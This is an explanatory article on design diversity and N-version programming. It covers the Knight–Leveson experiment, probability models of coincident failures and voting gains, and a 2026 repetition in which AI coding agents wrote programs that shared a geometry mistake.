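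Another group of faults shows how teams with different algorithms can miss the same case. The sensors sit on four faces, and the program compares each pair of faces, making six comparisons. A faulty face normally causes its three comparisons to fail, but sometimes two good faces also disagree, so four fail. Five versions from three universities mishandled this case. One counted each failed comparison twice, once for each face, and had no rule for a total of eight. Another shut the system down if four or more comparisons failed. A third checked the faces in a fixed order and went wrong in only three of the 15 possible arrangements.

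Knight and Leveson say that the NASA group, which used programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, also concluded that versions did not fail independently. This is the best answer to the complaint about Knight and Leveson's process, because Kelly took part in the NASA work.

### How much three versions gained

Voting may still be worthwhile even if versions do not fail independently. One can measure the gain by averaging the failure rates of all 2,925 possible groups of three from the 27 programs of 1986. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives a failure rate of 0.00069833 for a single version and 0.00003667 for a triple, which is 19 times lower. The reply's rounded figures, 0.0007 and 0.00004, give a factor of about 17.

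The failure counts in the 1986 paper reproduce this result. When exactly two versions fail on an input, only the 25 triples that contain both fail, or one triple in 117, and when eight versions fail, one triple in five does. Adding up all 1,255 coincident failures in this way gives 36.7 failures per million for the average triple. Inputs on which three or more versions failed account for 87 percent of that.

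If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the average triple would have failed about 1.1 times in a million, roughly 640 times less often than a single version. Because the failures were not independent, the triple failed over 30 times more often than that, but still 19 times less often than a single version. By the same counting, groups of five failed 9.6 times in a million, 73 times less often than a single version.

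Voting helped the NASA programs less in most conditions. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the average failure rates for each of the six sensor conditions, listed here from the lowest single-version rate to the highest.

| One version | Three versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2 |
| 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4 |
| 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 5 |
| 0.000472 | 0.000140 | 3 |
| 0.006387 | 0.000100 | 64 |
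| 0.028928 | 0.002400 | 12 |

Estimates of the overall gain range from a factor of 4 to 30. The reply's table implies 30, with a failure rate of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three. The six triple rates above average 0.00045, which implies 13, and Walker and Caglayan's published counts give the same figure. Bishop gives 4. Much of the difference seems to depend on how one treats the two bad programs. A real triple can include each of them only once, but Walker and Caglayan also model an unlimited population of programs like these twenty, from which a triple could contain the equivalent of two copies of the worst one. That model gives a gain of just under 5.

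An average also doesn't show how much the benefit of voting depends on luck in the choice of versions. According to Bishop, between 60 and 80 percent of the NASA triples, depending on the sensor condition, masked every failure. One triple in ten reduced failures by 20 percent or less. Someone who commissions three programs cannot tell in advance how well their triple will mask failures.

After the first acceptance test in the UI/Rockwell experiment, the average group of three versions was about 13 times more reliable than a single version, or about 58 times when the voter could also correct the versions' errors. The critics' improved method produced much better programs, but the gain from plain voting was no larger than in 1986.

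### Three ordinary versions or one good one

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that even this reduced gain could justify the cost. Three versions cost roughly three times as much as one, but three ordinary programs and a voter are the better purchase if spending the same money on a single program makes it less than 19 times as reliable. Hatton also expected the gain from voting to grow as the versions improved, which would make diversity most worthwhile where reliability mattered most.

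Littlewood and colleagues checked the second part against the 1986 data. They removed the least reliable programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. Removing version 22, the worst, halved the average failure rate of single versions but hardly changed that of triples. The gain dropped from 19 to 11, because version 22 mostly failed alone and the other two programs in a triple had been outvoting it. The gain fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. Removing the best programs instead mostly lowered the gain. On the whole this agrees with Hatton, though the highest figures rest on very few joint failures.

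The NASA data suggest the opposite. The gain was between 2 and 5 in the four conditions where single versions were most reliable, and larger in the two where they failed most. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. But in their models, the dependence between versions can rise or fall as programs improve, and they reject Hatton's conclusion that diversity is always cheaper. Before paying for several versions, a developer would need to know how strongly their failures will be correlated, and nobody knows how to predict that.

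The comparison also depends on how much the developer would gain by spending the money on testing instead. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reanalyse six programs whose faults earlier researchers had removed one by one. In the first program, each repair divided the failure rate by about four on the fitted trend, so two more repairs would match the 19-fold gain from three versions. The other programs would have needed between one and six. At a failure rate of 0.0007, the next failure appears after about 1,400 inputs on average, so finding it takes little testing if someone can supply the correct answers. This suggests that more testing could be a reasonable alternative to three versions at the reliability of the 1986 programs, but a less attractive one as failures grow rarer and take longer to find.

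The money for extra versions could be spent on other methods. Walker and Caglayan compared voting with recovery blocks, which run versions in turn until one passes an acceptance check. For three programs like NASA's, the recovery block is better if the check misses fewer than about 19.5 percent of wrong outputs and its misses are unrelated to the programs' failures. Bishop points out that programs written to one specification all inherit its mistakes, and suggests that it may make more sense to add a protective system that works on a different principle. Knight and Leveson, who would not have made N-version programming their first choice, complained that no university experiment except Shimeall and Leveson's had compared it with its alternatives.

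### Reliability too high to test

Some systems need much more than a nineteenfold gain. US aviation rules require failures of critical systems in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue that testing cannot confirm a rate that low, whether a system runs one program or several.

Suppose a system is required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. One failure is too little evidence to tell this system reliably from one that fails ten times as often. That takes three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

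Assuming independence seems to make it possible to estimate failure probabilities too low to measure directly. Testing can show that a program fails about once in a million executions. If three such programs fail independently, a majority of them fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. At one execution per second, the system fails with probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the same test results are compatible with any probability from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

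Estimating the dependence does not help, because a pair of versions cannot be more likely to fail together than the system is to fail. If the system's rate has to be below 10⁻⁹, so do the rates for all three pairs, and measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷. An experimenter who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely see no coincident failure and might conclude that the versions were independent, although the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than it would be with independent versions.

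Experiments can show that independence fails, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot show that it holds for systems as reliable as airliners need. More complex models of coincident failures have the same problem, because researchers can check them only against programs whose failures are frequent enough to observe.

The argument does not favour a single program over three. Butler and Finelli say that experiments cannot show whether N-version programming or formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) is better at this level, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or other reasoning.

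Their argument is also weaker for systems with lower reliability targets. *Modelling software design diversity* contrasts flight control with safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as the reactor protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These safety systems often have relatively modest reliability requirements. If the target is one failure in 10,000 demands, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough to support it with 95 percent confidence. Engineers can then test the complete voting system without assuming anything about how its versions fail.

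## Why separate efforts fail on the same inputs: two probability models

The Knight–Leveson experiment found that programmers who never spoke to each other still wrote programs that failed together. In January 1985, a year before the experiment's journal paper, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that accounts for this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They assumed that the versions are developed entirely separately, and showed that when some inputs are harder to handle than others, the versions still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

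### The difficulty function

The model has two random draws. The first picks an input x according to how often each input occurs in service. The second picks a version from all the programs that people might write for the specification, as if thousands of teams had been commissioned to write the same program. The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of all these possible programs that fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors", and later authors renamed it the difficulty function.

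A finished program either fails on a given input or does not, so the probability of failure, θ, comes from not knowing which program one will get. *Modelling software design diversity* gives an example in which only four programs are possible for a specification, and a team would write them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. θ is 0.6 for an input on which only the second and third programs fail, and 0.1 for an input on which only the first fails. Organising the work differently would change the probabilities of the four programs, and therefore θ.

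Some inputs have a high θ because they are hard to program for. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of aircraft control software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air. But θ is the proportion of programs that fail on an input, whatever the reason. If the specification contains a mistake and every team follows it, θ is 1 on the affected inputs, even if the task is simple.

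The failure rate p of a randomly drawn version on a random input is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

### Independent on every input, correlated over all of them

Suppose two teams each produce a version, and each version fails on a particular input x with probability θ(x). Because the versions are drawn independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². So for any known input, seeing the first version fail doesn't change the probability that the second fails.

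In service, however, the inputs vary. The probability that both versions fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, p², is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for all inputs that can occur. So if difficulty varies, randomly drawn versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

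Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to explain how separate efforts can fail on the same inputs. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins. Each coin therefore shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on the first makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition applies, which raises the chance of a tail on the second.

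In the same way, one version's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which raises the probability that the second version fails from p to p + Var(θ)/p. According to Littlewood, an engineer named Hughes developed a similar model for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of the software work. If one of two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

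We can therefore tell little about whether versions are independent from how reliable they are. Versions that fail on 40 percent of inputs are independent if θ is 0.4 for every input, and versions that rarely fail are dependent if their failures cluster on particular inputs. The result also describes an average over many draws, so two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a coin landing heads twice in a row, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

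Difficulty can vary between inputs even if programmers find them all equally hard. One reason, which Bishop noticed in the launch interceptor problem, is that a mistake in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition holds. Suppose two programs each miscalculate one condition, independently, with probabilities a and b, and the other conditions are all false with probability P₀. The programs then fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together with probability abP₀. If their failures were independent, they would fail together with probability abP₀², so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as they would be under independence. If the other conditions are all false on one input in 50, the factor is 50, whatever a and b are.

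This solved a puzzle in the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a reactor protection system. Some pairs of faults had little or nothing in common and had different failure rates, yet they showed nearly the same excess of joint failures. The faulty conditions fed into the same kind of "or" operation, so the same inputs exposed them.

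### Four ways to fail once in a hundred

On an input with difficulty θ, a vote of three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the formula for independent versions with θ in place of p. Averaging this over all inputs gives the failure rate of the vote.

The next table applies it to four cases, each with an average failure rate of 1 percent. Versions never fail on inputs not listed for a case.

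| Difficulty of the inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on all inputs | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0298% |
| θ = 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| θ = 0.8 on 1.25% of inputs | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

When every input is equally difficult, the versions fail independently and a vote of three reduces the failure rate by a factor of almost 34. When the same failures are concentrated on a tenth of the inputs, the factor drops below four. If each version fails on a difficult input with probability θ = 0.5, a vote of three also fails half the time, so voting doesn't help. If θ = 0.8, the majority is wrong on a difficult input 89.6 percent of the time, which is worse than a single version.

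Voting helps on inputs where θ is below one half and hurts by the same amount on inputs where θ is equally far above it. With three versions, voting lowers the failure probability from 0.2 to 0.104 on an input with θ = 0.2, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.896 on an input with θ = 0.8. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this symmetry holds for any odd number of versions. Voting is therefore at least as good on average as a single version if, at every distance from one half, inputs with θ below one half are at least as common as inputs with θ above it. This condition always holds if θ never exceeds one half. If failures were independent, an average failure rate below one half would be enough. But in the last row of the table, voting makes matters worse even though the average failure rate is only 1 percent.

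### What more versions can achieve

Consider what happens on one input as the number of versions grows. The share of versions that fail gets closer and closer to θ(x), just as the share of heads in a long series of tosses approaches the probability of heads. If θ(x) is below one half, a majority will eventually almost always be right. If it is above one half, a majority will eventually almost always be wrong. At exactly one half, the vote stays a coin toss. The failure rate of a very large vote is therefore

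the proportion of inputs with θ above ½, plus half the proportion with θ equal to ½.

For the four cases in the table, the limits are 0, 0, 1 and 1.25 percent. When there are only two possible outputs, these are also the rates at which the system gives a wrong answer. With more than two, a plurality vote may be wrong less often.

The failure rate need not fall steadily towards its limit as versions are added. Each extra pair of versions makes the vote more reliable on inputs with θ below one half and less reliable on inputs with θ above one half. Eckhardt and Lee construct a case in which seven versions are better than any other number. In another, the first few extra versions help, but a vote among enough versions is less reliable than a single version. They thought values of θ as high as 0.6 were perhaps unlikely in practice, but had no data to estimate them.

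They considered another case more realistic, in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no version to fail and θ lies between 0.01 and 0.1 on the rest, with higher values increasingly rare. A single version then fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Using five versions reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula gives a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions rather than the five calculated under independence. So even when no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, assuming independence can make the calculated failure rate wrong by a factor of thousands.

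### Two development methods instead of one

In this model, all teams draw from the same population of programs, so all versions have the same difficulty function. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that are required to use different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing.

Let θA(x) be the probability that a program written by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If one team uses each method, both programs fail on x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

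P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals that function's variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written by method A fail on 1.8 percent of the first kind and 0.2 percent of the second, and programs by method B do the reverse. Each method has an average failure rate of 1 percent. Two programs by method A fail together on 0.0164 percent of inputs, compared with 0.01 percent if their failures were independent. A program by method A and one by method B fail together on only 0.0036 percent. In theory, then, programs written by deliberately different methods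 can fail together less often than independent programs would.

Mixing methods may be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is thus at least as good as the average of the two single-method pairs. For methods of equal average quality, *Modelling software design diversity* therefore treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the pessimistic extreme. But a mixed pair may be worse than the better single-method pair. If method B's programs are much less reliable, two programs by method A may be the better choice, even if B's programs mostly fail on different inputs.

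These results concern systems that fail only if all versions fail, such as a fail-safe pair. For a majority vote, diversity can make failure more likely. Suppose three kinds of rare input each make up 0.5 percent of the total. All programs written by methods A and B fail on the first kind, all those by B and C on the second, and all those by A and C on the third. Each method then fails on 1 percent of inputs, and so does a vote among three programs from the same method. A vote among one program from each method fails on all three kinds, or 1.5 percent of inputs.

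| System | One method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pair that fails only if both versions fail | 1% | 0.5% |
| Majority vote of three | 1% | 1.5% |

A mixed pair fails together on only one of the three kinds. In a triple with one program by each method, two programs fail on every kind and outvote the correct one. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best combination of methods for a vote of three without assumptions nobody can check in practice.

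### Evidence for negative covariance

There is little evidence that different methods can produce negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of data. It was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment by Knight and Ammann, in which the researchers had planted errors in programs. *Modelling software design diversity* describes the second case as rather contrived. The calculation used 13 programs for one method and 29 for the other, far more than any real project would have.

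In PODS, researchers took early versions of the programs, switched faults on one at a time or in pairs, and measured how often each pair caused a joint failure. Bishop reports that some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts and others far less, by margins well beyond what chance could explain. The pairs that failed together far less often were in similar functions that output a single bit. One program's fault could cause a failure only when the correct output was 0, and the other's only when it was 1, so they never failed together.

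This mechanism shows that negative covariance between failures is possible, but nobody had chosen the teams' methods to produce it. The same project also had many positively correlated pairs, most of them due to problems in the requirements. Neither experiment therefore shows that a manager can obtain negative covariance by prescribing different methods.

Measuring the covariance in advance is harder still, because estimating a difficulty function takes many programs written for the same specification. Programming contests can supply these. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) used more than 2.5 million programs submitted to a contest website for over 1,500 problems. But the developer of a new control system has only a few versions, and so cannot tell whether the covariance is negative.

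### Correlation and the effective number of votes

It would be convenient to have a single number for how strongly versions depend on each other. The usual choice is the pairwise correlation ρ. Score each version 1 if it fails on an input and 0 if it does not. A score with average p has variance p(1 − p), and by Eckhardt and Lee's formula the covariance of two versions' scores is Var(θ). The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

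ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 if all inputs are equally difficult and 1 if every input causes either all versions or none to fail. For the four cases with a 1 percent failure rate, it is 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.80. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses the same expression for repeated answers from one language model, with questions as the inputs.

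The effective number of votes translates ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. If each of N votes has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, ten votes are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones and a hundred to 9.2. Adding votes never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

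The effective number of versions is the right measure for someone who averages numerical estimates and wants to know how much random variation remains. But the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how many inputs cause more than half of the versions to fail. In the case with θ = 0.8 on 1.25 percent of inputs, a majority vote of three versions fails more often than one version does, even though their effective number is 1.16, slightly more than one.

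Two systems can also have the same failure rate and the same correlation but different vote accuracy. In one system, θ is 0.5 on 2 percent of inputs. In another, θ is 0.2 on 3.125 percent of inputs and 1 on another 0.375 percent. In both, a version fails on 1 percent of inputs, two versions fail together on 0.5 percent, and three versions have an effective number of 1.51. But a vote of three fails on 1 percent of inputs in the first system and 0.7 percent in the second. With very many versions, the vote fails on 1 percent and 0.375 percent of inputs, respectively.

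The difference comes from how often all three versions fail. Butler and Finelli give the exact failure probability of a three-version vote as the sum of the probabilities that each pair fails together, minus twice the probability that all three fail. An input on which all three fail is counted once for each of the three pairs but causes only one failed vote, so two of the counts are subtracted. The pairs contribute 1.5 percent in both cases. All three versions fail on 0.25 percent of inputs in one case and 0.4 percent in the other, so the vote fails on 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 percent and 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 percent of inputs. For a given amount of pairwise overlap, the vote fails less often when the failures are concentrated on inputs where all three versions fail.

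The effective number is most misleading when failures are rare. In the case that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, ρ is about 0.03, so five versions have an effective number of about 4.5, close to the 5 of independent versions. Yet a vote of the five fails roughly 27,000 times as often as it would with independent versions. When independent versions would almost never fail together, a correlation that hardly affects the variance can account for nearly all the joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one coefficient could describe the dependence, because the probability of matching errors is likely to vary from input to input.

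Correlation limits how much voting can change the failure rate. For questions with two possible outcomes, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the failure rate of a vote among very many versions is at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) above or below that of a single version. If a version fails on 20 percent of inputs, the difference is at most 3.2 percentage points when ρ is 0.9 and 28.8 points when ρ is 0.1. The second bound is too wide to show whether voting is worthwhile.

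## The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In 1984 Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs from classes at two universities. In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus obtained 48 programs for the same specification from AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write files, run programs and correct its own work, so it can turn a specification into finished code. Ron and colleagues wanted to know whether changing the agent, the model or the programming language makes the programs fail on different inputs.

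### An old specification and new programmers

The repeat experiment kept the launch interceptor problem, the acceptance test of 200 inputs, the comparison with a reference program on a million random inputs, and the statistical test of independence. It replaced the students with five agent systems: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Cursor, and the open-source OpenCode. Each system ran with two to six language models, which made 23 combinations. Each combination wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, the language the students had used.

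Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the requested program, five crashed as soon as they ran, and only four ran but gave a wrong output. The agents had no chance to repair a rejected program, as Shape of Code notes. All six of Cursor's programs passed, compared with 13 of 15 for Claude Code, 11 of 15 for Codex, 10 of 18 for OpenCode and 8 of 15 for Gemini. Pascal had the fewest passes, with 13 of 23, compared with 18 in Python and 17 in Rust.

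### How often the programs failed together

Twenty-seven of the agents' 48 programs never failed in a million runs, compared with six of the 27 student programs. Of the other 21, two failed between 10 and 99 times, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times despite having passed the acceptance test. The agents' programs averaged 387 failures each, compared with about 698 for the students' programs, though the two experiments may not have drawn their inputs from the same distribution.

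At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been 115.36, which gives a z of 29.20. Ron and colleagues therefore rejected independence, as Knight and Leveson had. They also ran the test separately for each language.

| Programs | Number | Inputs expected to defeat two or more | Inputs observed | Observed ÷ expected | z |
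|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 3.7 | 29.20 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 17.5 | 80.69 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 85 | 186.93 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 155 | 253.30 |

Ron and colleagues attribute the lower pooled z in the top row to the greater variety of the whole population, but most of the drop comes from the way the test counts. An input that defeats at least two programs counts once, however many it defeats. Each language already has 419 such inputs, and pooling all three adds only ten, so the languages must share nearly all of the 419. Pooling therefore barely changes the observed count, while the expected count rises with every pair of programs that pooling creates. The worst program alone accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115, because a program with that many failures would often coincide with others by chance. So the pooled ratio of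 3.7 understates how much the failures overlap across languages.

Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs, which is 1 if both fail on exactly the same inputs and undefined if either never fails. Of the 146 pairs that used different languages and had a defined correlation, 81 had a correlation of exactly 1. Changing the agent helped a little more. Among pairs with a defined correlation, 55 percent of those from different agents had a correlation of 1 and 32 percent had a correlation of zero or less, compared with 65 and 12 percent of those from the same agent.

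### The wrong circle

Most of the failures came from conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 holds if at least one set of three radar points, separated by given numbers of other points, does not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 requires this and also that at least one set fits inside a circle of a second radius. To test a set, a program must find the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three.

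The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest circle has radius 2, while the circle through all three has radius 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that makes this mistake reports that they do not. The error grows as the points approach a straight line. Moving the third point to (2, 0.1) leaves the smallest radius at 2 but raises the radius of the circle through all three to about 20.

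One of these programs, written in Pascal by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, first checks that no two points are farther apart than the diameter. That check is correct, and the points above pass it, but the program then computes the circle through all three and rejects them.

This mistake should show up often in a million random inputs, yet it shows up in only a few hundred. The masking that Bishop described for the launch problem probably explains this, since any other set of points that really doesn't fit hides the mistake. Masking may also explain why condition 2, which applies the same test to consecutive points, caused less trouble. An input with 50 points has 48 sets of three consecutive points, but if 47 points must lie between the members of a set, there is only one set to test for condition 9, and no other set can hide a mistake.

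Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition is difficult but not ambiguous, since the specification's test is whether the points "can be contained" in a circle of the given radius. Programs that the language models wrote separately failed together on this condition because of a misunderstanding of geometry. Knight and Leveson similarly blamed the students' shared faults on a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis.

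### Two ways to measure an angle

Conditions 3 and 10 are different because the specification permits two readings that give different results. Both test whether three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. An angle of 30 degrees measured one way is 330 degrees the other way, and the glossary that Knight and Leveson gave the students allows either direction. The choice of direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the supplied comparison function uses only six significant digits, so it can detect smaller differences between small numbers than between large ones.

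Suppose ε is 3 and the angle is 0.141591 radians. The lower threshold is 0.141593, so the angle is smaller to six digits and the condition holds. Measured the other way, the same angle is 6.141594 and the upper threshold is 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so they count as equal and the condition does not hold.

The reference program measures the angle the first way. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview measured it the second way, which the specification allows, but the experiment scored them as wrong in these borderline cases. Their disagreement with the reference program would matter for a voter, which needs the versions to agree, but it is unfair to call these failures faults.

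The remaining mistakes were more specific to individual programs. One was a wrong formula for the radius in condition 2. Another was to use the distance from a point to a line segment in condition 7, where the specification asks for the distance to the whole line, so the result was too large for a point beyond the end of the segment. Some programs also omitted the rule that conditions 8, 12 and 13 cannot hold when there are fewer than three points.

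### Eighteen programs and 419 inputs

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average group failed 130.99 times in a million, about a third of the single-program average of 387.44, and 11,844 groups never failed. They conclude that this confirms Hatton's claim that N-version programming is useful even when faults are correlated.

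The following reconstruction of where the gain came from is an inference from the published totals, and Ron and colleagues do not report it. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 4,590 groups with exactly two of the 18 (153 pairs, each combined with one of the 30 other programs) and 816 groups with three. Each of these 5,406 groups has 419 failures, so the average over all 17,296 possible groups is 130.96 failures.

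The last 0.03 comes from the ten other inputs on which two or more programs failed. If the same two programs, both outside the 18, fail on all ten, the 46 groups that contain both raise the average to 130.99, the published figure. The number of groups that never fail should then be 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844, which also matches the published figure. If 17 or 19 programs, rather than 18, failed on the 419 inputs, the average would be about 119 or 144.

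The correlations also fit. Of the 121 perfectly matching pairs, 120 come from 16 programs that fail on exactly the same inputs, and the last is the two programs that share the ten inputs. The remaining two of the 18 programs fail on other inputs as well, and one of them is the worst program in the experiment. The split of the matching pairs among the languages implies that the 18 consist of eight Rust, five Python and five Pascal programs. As a check, if eight Rust programs failed independently on 419 inputs each, their expected overlap would be 4.91, the same as the figure in the table.

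Shape of Code counts slightly more inputs that cause two or more programs to fail, with 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. The post does not explain the difference. If those counts are right, the shared group may be a little less uniform than in this reconstruction, but the overlap is still large.

### What the vote removed

In this reconstruction, an average program's 387 failures consist of about 157 on the 419 shared inputs and 230 on other inputs. An average group of three has 131 failures on the shared inputs and almost none elsewhere. Voting removed nearly all the failures on other inputs but only a sixth of those on the shared inputs. The models of Eckhardt and Lee predict this, because a randomly chosen program fails on a shared input with probability 18/48, or 0.375, and a majority of three fails with probability 0.313.

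One program caused about nine tenths of the individual failures. Without it, the average drops to 173 for single programs and 123 for groups of three, and the gain from voting falls from threefold to 1.4-fold. The gain in 1986 also depended heavily on outvoting the worst program, but it was still elevenfold after Littlewood and colleagues removed that program.

The average group of three student programs failed 36.7 times in a million. The agents wrote better programs on average than the students, but groups of three of the agents' programs failed three to four times as often as the students' groups. The students made more mistakes, and their mistakes were more varied. No input made more than eight of the 27 student programs fail, while each of the 419 inputs made at least 18 of the agents' 48 programs fail.

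A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being one of the 18 that fail on the 419 inputs. Picking three programs and taking a vote only lowers the chance of failure on those inputs to 31 percent. Drawing one program from each language doesn't help, since 32 percent of those groups fail on the same inputs, by the same reconstruction.

Larger groups do better, but slowly. The figures below follow from the reconstruction, apart from the first two, which Ron and colleagues measured.

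| Programs voting | Average failures in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 387 |
| 3 | 131 |
| 5 | about 111 |
| 11 | about 69 |
| 37 or more | 0 |

A wrong majority in a group of 37 takes 19 wrong programs, and only 18 of the 48 make the shared mistake, so a vote of all 48 would have been right on every input. This is the many-version limit for inputs on which fewer than half of all possible programs fail. But if six more of the 48 had made the same mistake, the vote would have had no correct majority. Two more combinations of agent and model making it in all three languages would have been enough.

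Stopping whenever the three programs disagree would have used the extra versions better than voting does. In 4,590 of the 5,406 groups that fail on the shared inputs, the third program gives the right answer but the other two outvote it. A system that stopped on disagreement would deliver a wrong result only when all three programs were wrong, which happens on about 20 inputs in a million for the average group, but it would also stop on about 1,000 inputs in a million. During development, each disagreement would give developers an input worth examining. Ron and colleagues similarly propose, as future work, using the correlated faults to find ambiguous passages in a specification.

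### How far the result carries

Ron and colleagues note that all these numbers come from one specification, and that a problem with less masking might show less overlap. They also note that each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so running the experiment again would change the exact counts. The results therefore don't show whether a model that chose the wrong circle would always choose it or did so by chance.

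Unlike the programs in the 1986 experiment, the 48 programs are also not separate efforts, because the same models wrote in all three languages. A model that misunderstands the smallest circle in Python may well misunderstand it in Rust. The proportion of programs with the mistake, 18 out of 48, depends on which models the experimenters chose and how many languages each one used, so it is a poor estimate of how many future programs would contain it.

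None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, while each of the other four agent systems produced at least one program that did. If failure were unrelated to the agent, 11 programs picked at random from the 48 would all be free of failures about once in 1,700 tries. This overstates the evidence, because Codex was singled out after its result was known and programs from one agent may resemble each other. Still, the choice of agent seems to have mattered more than the number of programs. A single Codex program would have done better than the average group of three from mixed agents. Without Codex, 18 of the remaining 37 programs share the mistake, and a vote of all 37 would be right by one vote.

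A developer could not have seen any of this in advance. Codex had four of its 15 attempts rejected, a worse record than Cursor or Claude Code, and the acceptance test could not distinguish its programs from those that contained the wrong circle. A developer would have needed the reference program and a long run of tests to learn that Codex was the best choice. With that program, finding the shared mistake in a single program would take about 2,400 random inputs on average, and repairing it might take fewer resources than running three programs permanently.

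The problem may also have been in the models' training data. Teachers still use the published specification. *Assignment #1* (2022), from a software engineering course at the Swedish university KTH, required student groups to implement it and publish their code on a platform such as GitHub. *Decide*, by daDevBoat, is one such solution in Java, written from a version of the specification that John Regehr and Martin Monperrus had adapted. Monperrus also co-authored the 2026 experiment. Nobody has shown that any of the models learned from solutions like these. If they did, their programs may be better than they would be on a new problem, and a mistake common in the published solutions could have reached several models at once.

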